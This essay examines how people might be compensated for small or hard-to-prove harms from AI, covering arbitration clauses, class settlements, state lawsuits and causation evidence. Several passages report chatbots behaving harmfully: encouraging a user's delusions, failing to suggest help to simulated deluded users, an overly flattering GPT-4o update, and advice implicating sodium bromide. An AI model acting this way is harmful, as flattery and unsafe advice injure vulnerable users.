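Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid them to do so as a group. The Supreme Court enforced such a *class waiver* in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer cited Judge Richard Posner's earlier observation that almost nobody would sue individually over $30.

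The available figures support Posner. A 2015 US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of arbitration in markets such as credit cards and payday loans found only about 25 cases a year in which consumers claimed $1,000 or less.

AI developers don't all use these clauses. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required arbitration and barred class actions, unless the user opted out within 30 days. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, instead sent consumers' disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

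Lawyers can use a company's arbitration clause against it by filing thousands of separate claims. Companies often promise to pay most of the arbitrator's fees, so these claims can cost more in fees than a class action would. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021, after lawyers filed about 75,000 claims for owners of its Echo speakers. OpenAI's terms reduced this risk by sending similar claims to arbitration in batches of up to 50, but claims from 500,000 taxpayers would still make at least 10,000 batches.

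A class waiver normally binds only people who accepted the terms, not a stranger who loses money because of someone else's use of the model. Children who accepted the terms can often cancel the contract. These exceptions help with claims over data that a company took from children or from people who never signed up, but they don't help the typical adult who asked the model about a tax deduction.

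### How many people claim their money

Winning a class action or settling it doesn't put money in people's hands. They often have to send in a form, and most don't.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) used settlement administrators' records of 149 consumer cases. Where people had to file a claim, the median take-up rate was 9 percent. When cases were weighted by the number of people notified, the rate was 4 percent, so settlements that notified more people tended to have lower take-up. Emailed notices led to fewer claims than notices sent by post. This suggests that chatbot users may file few claims, because the developer may have only their email addresses.

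Claims rates for many AI harms would probably be even lower, because the study concentrated on cases in which the administrator could contact people directly. In *Poertner v. Gillette*, a case about batteries, an administrator told the court that the median claims rate in settlements with little or no direct notice was 0.023 percent, or about one person in 4,300.

Claim rates have been higher in more recent settlements with social media users. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million for using face recognition on photos of people in Illinois without proper consent, and more than a fifth of those eligible filed claims, for several hundred dollars each. In a later $725 million settlement over the sharing of users' data, people filed about 28 million claims, equal to 11 percent of the roughly 250 million people in the group, before administrators removed the invalid ones. Both cases attracted heavy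 publicity and had simple online forms.

Low take-up leaves many victims without compensation, but its effect on the developer depends on what happens to unclaimed money. Suppose 9 percent of the 500,000 taxpayers claim their $100, for a total of $4.5 million. If the developer promised to pay only the claims it receives, it keeps the other $45.5 million and pays for 9 percent of the harm. If it paid a fixed $50 million into a fund, it has paid for all the harm, even though 91 percent of the victims got nothing. The administrator can divide the remainder of the fund among those who claimed, or a judge can approve giving it to charity.

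A developer with its customers' payment details could credit their accounts directly, and take-up would be close to 100 percent. This would work for subscription overcharges, but for tax losses someone would first have to work out who had suffered them.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment an AI developer has agreed to make to a large group of people is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with owners of book copyrights. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the owners will receive about $3,000 per book. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and owners have filed claims for about 91 percent of them.

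The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The next year, Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could lawfully train its models on copyrighted books but had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. The settlement therefore pays for the pirated copies, but not for training on the books or for any sales that authors lose because people read a chatbot's output instead.

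The Anthropic case was much easier to settle than a case about wrong answers, partly because it had a list of works. The class covered only books with a standard identifying number and a copyright registration made within set time limits. These conditions and the removal of duplicates excluded most of the more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded. But the conditions also let authors look up a title and learn at once whether it was included.

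The other was that American copyright law lets a court award damages without proof of what the owner lost: between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the minimum is about $362 million and the maximum is more than $72 billion. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle, even though one pirated copy had probably cost most authors far less than $3,000.

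The size of the payment also helps explain the high claim rate. An author will fill in a form for $3,000, and publishers have staff who can do so for thousands of titles. A settlement offering chatbot users $40 each would be unlikely to reach a 91 percent claim rate.

For most small harms from AI, there is no list of losses and no fixed sum for each one. Chat logs record what a model told people about their taxes, for example, but nobody keeps a list of which answers were wrong or cost someone money. Compiling one would require reading private conversations and comparing them with tax records.

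Legislators could supply the fixed sum more easily than the list. An Illinois law, for instance, sets damages of $1,000 for carelessly collecting someone's face or fingerprint data without consent, which is why Facebook paid so much. But a fixed sum is worth little if the company can't pay it. In 2025, Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from photos on the internet, settled claims under that law and others by offering the victims a 23 percent ownership stake, then worth about $52 million.

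Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November. These payments cover about 70 percent of each award, and the rest will follow once Anthropic has made its last payment into the fund.

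Even a list of works doesn't remove every individual question. When an author and a publisher disagree about how to split the money for a book, the administrator leaves that book out of the first round of payments, and a special master can settle the dispute.

### Paying by formula after the Deepwater Horizon spill

A formula can replace some individual proof when there is no such list. The largest example followed the April 2010 explosion of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for the oil company BP. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Hotels lost bookings, fishing crews lost their catch, and businesses well inland lost customers. The United States was just coming out of a recession, so it was hard to tell how much of a firm's losses the oil had caused.

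BP first paid through a claims facility run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. In about 18 months, the facility paid some $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses. Once it had accepted a loss and paid an emergency or interim claim, it offered a "quick payment" of $5,000 to an individual or $25,000 to a business. Those who took it needed no further documents but had to give up the right to sue.

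In 2012 a class action settlement replaced the facility. It divided the coast into zones and presumed that the spill had caused the losses of most businesses nearest the water. Many businesses farther away could establish causation from their accounts alone, if their revenue had fallen by a set percentage for several months after the spill and then recovered in 2011. For example, a restaurant whose summer revenue was $100,000 in 2009, $80,000 in 2010 and $95,000 in 2011 could qualify without showing that any customer had stayed away because of oil.

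BP soon complained that the administrator was paying businesses the spill had not hurt. A builder who lost a contract in the summer of 2010 for an unrelated reason and won another in 2011 could still satisfy the formula. Judge Edith Brown Clement, who agreed with BP, cited awards to a phone shop that had burned down and to an RV park owner who had lost the park to foreclosure before the spill.

The courts made the administrator match each firm's revenue more carefully with its expenses, but otherwise BP lost. It had agreed to the formula, and its lawyers had acknowledged that some payments would go to firms whose losses had other causes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2014. BP had first estimated the cost of this settlement and a smaller medical one at $7.8 billion, but payments for economic and property losses alone eventually passed $10 billion.

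BP was right that the formula paid some claimants for losses it had not caused, but the formula also reached far more claimants who deserved payment. Requiring proof of the cause of each loss would have used up a good part of the money, and many small firms would have given up.

Under a formula for wrong tax answers, a developer might pay anyone who asked its chatbot about a deduction and later received a penalty notice for claiming it. Suppose 800,000 people qualify, but only 500,000 of them would have avoided the penalty with a correct answer. At $100 each, the developer would pay $80 million for $50 million of harm. The developer would still save money by preventing wrong answers, but it would also have reason to fight the formula, as BP did.

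The Deepwater formula also relied on the date of the spill, the location of each business and the monthly accounts that most businesses kept. Such information is often missing for harms from AI. A tax penalty leaves a record, but wasted hours, a poor purchase or a worse decision about a pension usually leave none that could be used in a formula.

### How a state can sue without finding each victim

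Attorneys general, the chief lawyers of the American states, can sue over deceptive or unfair business practices. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer. By the same reasoning, an arbitration clause in a chatbot's terms of use does not stop a state from suing.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the complaint makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and its Attorney General is also seeking damages on behalf of residents.

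Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They use the same lawyers and much of the same text, but each sued in its own courts. Texas sued nine days later (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, 42 states are investigating the company.

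In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan summarises the main allegation of the October suits as marketing ChatGPT as safe while cutting short the work needed to make it safe. To win penalties for deception, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. It usually doesn't have to show that anyone believed them or that a particular user lost money. States therefore largely avoid having to prove specific causation, which is a major obstacle for individuals.

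The same feature means the penalty can be far larger or smaller than the harm. If a court counts each of the 500,000 taxpayers as a separate violation, Florida's maximum penalty is $5 billion, a hundred times their losses. The maximum falls to $10,000 if the court counts one advertising campaign as one violation. A developer can't easily decide how much to spend on safety when the penalty could fall anywhere in that range.

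Deception claims also punish a company more for what it said about its product than for what the product did. ChatGPT already carries a notice that it can make mistakes. If a developer prominently warned users that its tax answers were unreliable, many would still follow them and lose just as much, but the state would have a weaker case. Claims for unfair practices can also cover harmful design, and Florida's negligence and strict liability claims don't depend on a false statement. But with those claims, the state may still have to argue about what caused the harm.

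States have already used consumer law successfully against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to Platformer, a New Mexico verdict cost Meta $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about children's safety, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in other relief. OpenAI will probably raise some of the defences Meta used, including free speech.

States also have to pay for lawyers. The Iowa Attorney General asked for permission to hire a private firm on a *contingent fee*, under which the firm is paid only if it wins. The request describes the claims as new, complex and not yet decided by any court. A firm paid this way will prefer cases with large possible penalties, so a state is unlikely to sue a small company whose budgeting chatbot cost its users $20 each.

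### Meta's settlement with the states

The October 2026 suits came seven weeks after Meta settled with nearly every state. The states had sued in October 2023, accusing Meta of designing its apps to keep teenagers using them compulsively, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing.

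JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) values the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The states may not receive all of the $17.1 billion. PPC Land (2026) added up the payments listed in the main agreement and found that $12.19 billion is guaranteed and the maximum is $17.21 billion.

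Meta owes most of the difference only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube become subject to similar limits on teenagers' use and the most profitable rivals also have to pay comparable sums. These conditions are unrelated to how many teenagers Meta harmed. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urges TikTok and YouTube to join.

The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year for ten years. In July, Meta reported quarterly advertising revenue of $59.36 billion. At that rate, each year's instalments equal less than two days of advertising revenue. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that the four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion. The guaranteed total is about 6 percent of that, though the states' demand is a poor guide to what a court would have awarded.

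A company that expects to pay $12 billion for a harmful design has some reason to avoid one. Once Meta has settled, however, its instalments don't rise if its apps harm more teenagers. Under the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states, payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, which pushed up the price of cigarettes and discouraged smoking. Meta's payments don't raise the price of Instagram or discourage people from using it.

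The new rules for Meta's apps probably do more for safety than the money does. Teenagers will by default have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote critics who object that the settlement still allows infinite scroll and relies too heavily on parents. Most of the auditor's recommendations are not binding. But the courts can enforce the limits on use, and individual claims for damages rarely lead to enforceable limits.

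### Where the states' money goes

This settlement pays nothing directly to teenagers whom Instagram harmed. Individuals can still bring their own claims, but JURIST reports that the agreement gives them no new right to sue if Meta breaks the rules. Families who sue must still prove what caused their child's injury.

The money goes to the states. The permitted uses include crisis lines, after-school programmes and training for doctors, but PPC Land describes them as "listed rather than mandated". California sets aside $50 million from each of its first two annual payments for grants and consumer relief, so some of that could reach individuals. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the rest, though the agreement earmarks it for addressing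 social media-related harms to young people.

Other states are making their own plans. GBH (2026), a public broadcaster in Boston, reports that some of the Massachusetts money would go into the state's general budget. *How Minnesota could spend its $200 million Meta settlement* (Van Oot, 2026) explains that lawmakers have to act before anyone can spend the money.

Washington State faces a projected $4 billion shortfall. On 5 December, KIRO 7's *Wash. Attorney General plans to transfer $30 million from Meta settlement* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general would hand over the money in January, hoping lawmakers would use it to protect youth programmes from cuts. That is a sensible use, but if the state would have funded the programmes anyway, the settlement has helped taxpayers rather than young people.

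The tobacco settlement is a discouraging precedent. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 30 percent of their tobacco money into health care, 23 percent into closing budget gaps and less than 4 percent into tobacco control.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) argues that attorneys general and judges should direct settlement money to consumer education, digital literacy, independent researchers and better-equipped investigators. It reasons that harms from AI resemble a public health crisis more than a set of separate injuries, and that fines do little good once they go into a state's general budget.

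Some class action settlements give money to organisations when each person's share would be tiny. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had passed on people's search terms to other websites. After legal costs, that would have left about 4 cents for each of some 129 million users, so the settlement directed the money to six research and advocacy organisations, which was a better use of it. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 because it was unclear whether any of the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

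A resilience fund is much harder to justify where people have lost $100 or more, because the money would help future users and leave those who paid the penalties with nothing. The fund also would not by itself change what a developer pays for the next wrong answer. It might be most useful for hiring researchers and investigators to measure how much harm each model causes, since later lawsuits and an experience-rated fund would both need that evidence. Digital literacy classes could also reduce losses, but they leave prevention to users when a developer could often do it more cheaply.

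### Small losses that nobody pays for

The prospects differ greatly from one kind of small loss to another.

| Loss | Class action | Payment by list or formula | Suit by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 tax penalty after a wrong answer | Difficult: conversations differ, and the terms may forbid it | Possible with chat logs and penalty notices | Possible if the developer exaggerated its accuracy, but users may get nothing |
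| Leaked data that nobody has misused | Often only in state courts | Possible, because the company knows whose data it held | Possible under privacy or consumer law |
| $300 lost to a cloned voice | Very difficult: the victims and models differ | Only if someone can identify the model | Weak unless the developer misled the public or designed the product unfairly |
| Wasted time or a slightly worse decision | Practically none | None, because there is no record | Only as part of a broader case |

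Users with tax penalties are the most likely to gain from a better system, because they have a measurable loss and usually some evidence. Now, a state might punish the developer without compensating these users, and a class action might fail before a judge considers whether the model's answers were wrong. If the developer was honest about its model's weaknesses and there was no easy way to check for the errors, users have no claim under negligence or deception law.

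None of these routes can compensate people for losses they don't notice. Someone who chose a slightly worse savings account on a chatbot's advice may lose $40 a year for a decade without suspecting it. A state could win penalties for misleading claims about the advice, but it couldn't refund people it had no way to identify.

Victims who never used the model also struggle to recover small losses. A woman who sends $300 to a fraudster imitating her son's voice with AI can prove her loss from bank records. But the fraudster may have used any of a dozen voice models, including one that anybody can download and run. Unless the police catch him or the recording contains some trace of the software, she can't identify a developer to sue, and no state can include her loss in a case against one.

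## What it takes to show that a model caused harm

A woman who loses $300 to a cloned voice can be fairly sure that a voice model made the fraud possible, but she can't say whose model it was. When a heavy chatbot user has a breakdown, the family knows which chatbot was involved but not whether the breakdown would have happened without it.

Many other losses can be traced to their cause without statistics. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the standard manual for American federal judges, notes that courts may not need scientific studies when a cause is well understood or its effect follows quickly. For example, when a model gives a wrong tax answer, the conversation, the tax return and the penalty notice together show most of what happened. Population studies matter when a harm has many other common causes, as mental health crises do.

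### From the rate of harm to one person's odds

The *relative risk*, written *RR*, is the risk of a harm among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who weren't exposed. The attributable fraction is then

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot have a crisis in a given year, and 15 in every 100,000 users do. The relative risk is 1.5. If the two groups are otherwise alike, 10 of the 15 users would have had a crisis anyway, so the chatbot accounts for the other five, or a third of the cases. It would account for half of the cases at a relative risk of 2, and 80 percent at a relative risk of 5.

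American officials use the same calculation for nuclear weapons workers with cancer. CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* defines the probability that radiation caused a cancer as the risk from radiation divided by the sum of that risk and the ordinary risk of the cancer.

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. When the relative risk is above 2, the attributable fraction is above 50 percent, so if nothing else is known about an exposed patient, the exposure probably caused their illness. Some American courts therefore let a jury decide specific causation once good studies show that an exposure more than doubles the risk, and some dismiss claims that rest on a smaller increase. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, which advises the British government, uses doubled risk in a similar way to decide when a cancer counts as work-related. Its *Review of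 the Terms of Prescription for Cancers Due to Ionising Radiation* (2016) explains the test.

Lawyers devised this threshold. Epidemiologists, who study whether an exposure causes disease in a group, don't use it, and many of them object to turning a group result into a probability for one person. Courts disagree about the threshold. Green and colleagues cite a federal court in New Jersey that treated a relative risk of 2 as useful evidence but not as a requirement. In a vaccine case, a judge accepted that studies showing a smaller increase in risk can support a claim. The disagreement probably continues, since Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a blog post by a critic of the chapter, reports that much of the chapter carried over into the manual's 2025 edition.

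### Thirteen thousand crises, three thousand of them caused by the model

In a hypothetical case, 10 of every 100,000 non-users and 13 of every 100,000 users of a chatbot have a crisis each year, and the chatbot is the only reason for the difference. Among 100 million users, there are 13,000 crises a year. Without the chatbot there would have been 10,000, so it caused 3,000 of them, or 23 percent. If each crisis costs $100,000, the chatbot does $300 million of harm a year.

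| Rule | People paid | Each receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court that requires a probability above 50 percent | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| A fund that presumes causation for every user | 13,000 | $100,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Payment in proportion to the attributable fraction | 13,000 | About $23,000 | $300 million |

The court is probably right about each claimant it turns away, because the odds are more than three to one that something else caused that person's crisis. But the court leaves 3,000 injured people with nothing. The fund pays all of them, along with 10,000 people whom the chatbot didn't harm.

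Presuming causation from crude criteria can exclude people who should be compensated as well as pay people whose harm had another cause. An American law compensates people who developed certain cancers after living downwind of nuclear tests. In 2005 it covered only listed parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. The National Research Council's *Expanding RECA Eligibility* (2005) pointed out that residents of some counties in Idaho and Montana had received the highest average thyroid doses but could not claim. Doses also varied widely within a county. In Custer County, Idaho, people born in 1930 received less than a tenth of the dose of those born at the start of 1952, who were babies when the fallout arrived. The council recommended basing eligibility on each person's estimated probability of causation instead of residence alone. A fund that presumed causation for every chatbot user would make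 a similar mistake by treating someone who once asked for a recipe the same as someone who talked to the chatbot for ten hours a day.

### When an average hides the people most at risk

A relative risk of 1.3 is an average, and the risk may be much higher for some users. Suppose 5 million of the 100 million users spend hours a day with the chatbot, and 50 in every 100,000 of them have a crisis. This group has 2,500 crises, and the chatbot caused 2,000 of them. The other 95 million users have 10,500 crises, and the chatbot caused 1,000 of them. The totals are still 13,000 crises and 3,000 caused by the chatbot.

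The heavy users now have a relative risk of 5 and an attributable fraction of 80 percent, so they can satisfy the court. The court awards compensation to 2,500 people, much closer to the 3,000 harmed than the zero in the first calculation. Nobody met the threshold in that calculation partly because the data combined all users. Separating the groups requires data on how long each person uses the chatbot, which the developer records.

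A claimant can also strengthen their case by ruling out other causes. Green and colleagues describe a disease in which genes account for half of the ordinary cases. If a test shows that genes didn't cause the claimant's illness, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough. A relative risk of 1.3 means three extra cases for every ten ordinary ones, so a chatbot user would have to rule out causes that account for more than seven of those ten. Few people could do that for a psychiatric crisis. Green and colleagues add that the method is of little use when most causes of a disease are unknown.

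### Whether the excess is real

These calculations assume that the chatbot caused the extra three cases per 100,000. But people with depression may be more likely to use chatbots. Suppose 55 in every 100,000 people with depression have a crisis each year, compared with 5 in every 100,000 others, and that using a chatbot doesn't change either rate. If 10 percent of non-users have depression, their overall rate is 10 per 100,000. If 16 percent of users have it, their rate is 13 per 100,000, which gives a relative risk of 1.3 even though the chatbot caused none of the crises.

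Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as depression, but not for traits they haven't thought of. Some epidemiologists whom Green and colleagues cite are wary of any relative risk below 2 from an observational study, and a few want it to be at least 3 before they take a causal link seriously.

Epidemiologists also judge whether a link is causal by asking whether other studies repeat the finding and whether the harm falls when the exposure stops. The first check is difficult with AI models because a developer may have replaced a model by the time a second team studies it, and a finding about one version may not apply to the next. The second is also difficult, but more promising when a developer withdraws a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, researchers gained a chance to compare crises among that model's heavy users before and after. That comparison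 would need account records matched to medical ones and would have to allow for the other models those users switched to.

Relative risk can also understate the number of people harmed. Suppose 10,000 crises would occur without a chatbot, and the chatbot causes 5,000 more but prevents 2,000 by calming other users. The total rises to 13,000. The formula attributes 23 percent of these crises to the chatbot, although it caused 38 percent. The formula's result can also be too low if the chatbot brings forward a crisis that would have happened later, although courts award less for such harms.

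### Proportional payment for nuclear workers

British nuclear workers can receive partial compensation when radiation may have caused their cancer. In the late 1970s, claimants backed by trade unions took legal action against British Nuclear Fuels over employees who had died of cancer. Some cases lasted more than five years, and both sides spent heavily on lawyers and experts. According to the Central Trade Union Committee's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), the company and the unions agreed in November 1982 to settle such cases by estimating the probability that radiation at work had caused the cancer.

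The employer supplies the worker's dose history and the union checks it. The scheme then combines the dose with what studies show about that type of cancer to estimate the probability that radiation caused it, giving the worker the benefit of the doubt where the science is uncertain. Elliott explains in *Occupational Harm Attributed to Ionizing Radiation Exposure* that the scheme starts from roughly the sum a successful lawsuit would bring and pays a share that rises with the probability. A worker gets a quarter of that sum if the probability is at least 20 percent, half from 30 percent, three quarters from 40 percent and all of it from 50 percent. Workers don't have to prove that the employer was careless, and they can still sue if they haven't accepted an award.

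Under those bands, each of the 13,000 chatbot users would receive $25,000, for a total of $325 million, which is close to the $300 million of harm. At other probabilities, payments would match the harm less closely. The scheme pays full compensation to a worker with a 50 percent probability and nothing to one with 19 percent.

The American programme for nuclear weapons workers is generous in a different way. It pays a lump sum ($150,000, according to Elliott) if the probability reaches 50 percent, but it uses the top of the uncertainty range (the 99th percentile) instead of the best estimate, so a worker whose best estimate is well below 50 percent can qualify if that estimate is uncertain enough. This rule would be hard to use for chatbots because there is so little evidence about their risks that the top of the range might exceed 50 percent for almost anyone.

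The main objection to proportional payment is that the total is right but much of it goes to the wrong people. The 3,000 users whom the chatbot harmed get 23 percent of their losses, and the other 77 percent goes to people it didn't harm. Judge Richard Posner, who has long argued for proportional damages, would accept this because the defendant still pays for the harm it caused. But as of 2011, no court had adopted the rule for toxic substances, according to Green and colleagues. The IAEA's *Methods for estimating the probability of cancer from occupational radiation exposure* (1996) found that other radiation schemes generally paid only if work was a more likely cause than everything else combined.

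Proportional payment also needs a good measure of exposure. Radiation has a unit of dose and decades of research on the risk at each level, but exposure records are often poor. British employers had to keep some workers' records for only two years, and other records were lost in office moves, fires and floods (Pinks and Frusher, *The Compensation Culture*). Researchers can count a chatbot user's hours and messages, but those counts don't distinguish an hour of help with spreadsheets from an hour discussing the user's suspicion that the neighbours are spies.

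The last weakness of proportional payment is that it relies on small relative risks, which are the least trustworthy. If depression explains the whole excess, a developer would pay $300 million a year despite having harmed nobody.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a different gap in the evidence. Judith Sindell's mother had taken the drug DES while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay according to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

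This *market-share liability* helps a claimant who can show what kind of product caused the harm but not which company made it. It would not help the family of a chatbot user who had a breakdown, because they know which company made the chatbot but lack proof that it caused the breakdown. It fits the woman who lost $300 to a cloned voice much better.

The rule has serious problems even for her. Most courts have confined it to practically identical products, such as DES pills, and many states have rejected it altogether. Voice models differ in quality and in safeguards against misuse. Nobody knows the market shares either, because anyone can copy a free model without telling its developer.

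### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has published the largest figures on users in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. The paper also estimates that 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

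These estimates measure only how often something looks wrong in a conversation, and many of the users counted may have been suicidal before they opened the app and turned to it for help. The estimates also have no comparison group. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4 percent of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. That annual figure can't be compared directly with a weekly one, but it shows that a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many distressed users even if it caused no distress. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its numbers might change a lot as its methods improved.

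The same measurements could provide some evidence about causes if they were repeated over time and broken down by model version. If signs of psychosis rose among users who received a new version and stayed flat among similar users who didn't, the new version would be a likely cause.

### Trials and surveys of chatbot users

The best evidence of general causation comes from randomised trials, because chance alone decides who gets which treatment. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a suspected poison, but the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) notes an exception for drugs whose benefits may outweigh their risks. Chatbots fit this exception, and several teams have run trials of them.

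*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

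Some trials find benefits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) offered about half of 210 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved more in the chatbot group. The trial tested a specialised product under clinical supervision, so it doesn't show that general-purpose chatbots are safe, but it does make it more plausible that a chatbot prevents some crises while causing others.

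No trial of this size could detect rare injuries. At 10 crises per 100,000 people a year, a group of 981 people would have about one crisis every ten years. To have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 13 per 100,000 from one of 10, researchers would need to follow roughly two million people in each group for a year.

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show whether the chatbot use or the distress came first. *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (Huang et al., 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The study covered many kinds of AI and measured ordinary symptoms, so it is weak evidence about breakdowns, but it is good evidence that the confounding in the earlier example happens in real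 life.

Researchers can also test the models without human users. Au Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user grew steadily more deluded. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or tried to calm things down. Like experiments that test chemicals on cells and animals, these tests make general causation more plausible by showing how harm could come about. They may also help to prove a design defect, but they can't show that a real person would have become ill.

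### Case reports and incident databases

Doctors' reports on single patients bear most directly on specific causation. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief. But she had also slept badly and was taking prescription stimulants, which can themselves bring on psychosis. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medicine, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the chatbot contributed, but nobody can say from this history whether she would have fallen ill without it.

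In a second case, Eichenberger and colleagues (2025) treated a 60-year-old man with paranoia and hallucinations who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide poisoning is what Green and colleagues call a *signature disease*, one that never occurs without a particular exposure, so there was no doubt about what had made him ill. It was unclear what ChatGPT had told him, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide as a substitute and gave no specific health warning.

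Case reports can't show how common such injuries are. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions. The true number is probably higher, since doctors who never ask about chatbots won't record their use. Doctors also recorded their impressions of causes without testing them, so the study is mainly evidence of how common these harms are.

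Incident databases are weaker evidence. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and a small non-profit organisation compile largely from news stories, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. Because journalists report a teenager's death but not a $100 tax penalty, the database is close to useless for measuring small losses. It is more helpful for showing that a developer had warning of a danger, which matters in a negligence claim.

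Incident reports can still start a proper investigation. After reports of bowel blockages in infants given RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, researchers compared 429 infants who had the blockage with 1,763 similar infants who didn't. The odds of a blockage were about 22 times higher in the two weeks or so after a first dose. The attributable fraction was therefore about 95 percent, so specific causation was hardly in doubt for an infant who fell ill in that period.

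A chatbot study could copy this design by comparing people admitted to hospital with psychosis to similar people who weren't and checking how both groups had used chatbots beforehand. The RotaShield researchers could look up vaccination dates in medical records, but the equivalent records for chatbots are held by the developers.

### Who holds the evidence

Users can usually download their own conversations unless they have deleted them. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within about 30 days. Almost everything else a claimant might need belongs to the developer: the scores from its monitoring software, the results of its safety tests, and the record of which model and hidden instructions were in use on a given day. An expert can run tests on the model the user talked to only if the developer has kept a copy.

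Developers also routinely give different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users, which outside researchers can't do. Before OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it tried the update on a small share of users, and they seemed to like it. Such trials usually measure whether users approve of the answers and keep coming back. If a developer also compared signs of crisis in the two groups, it would have randomised evidence of general causation on a scale that no university could match. Because that evidence could be used against it, a developer has little reason to make the comparison unless the law requires it.

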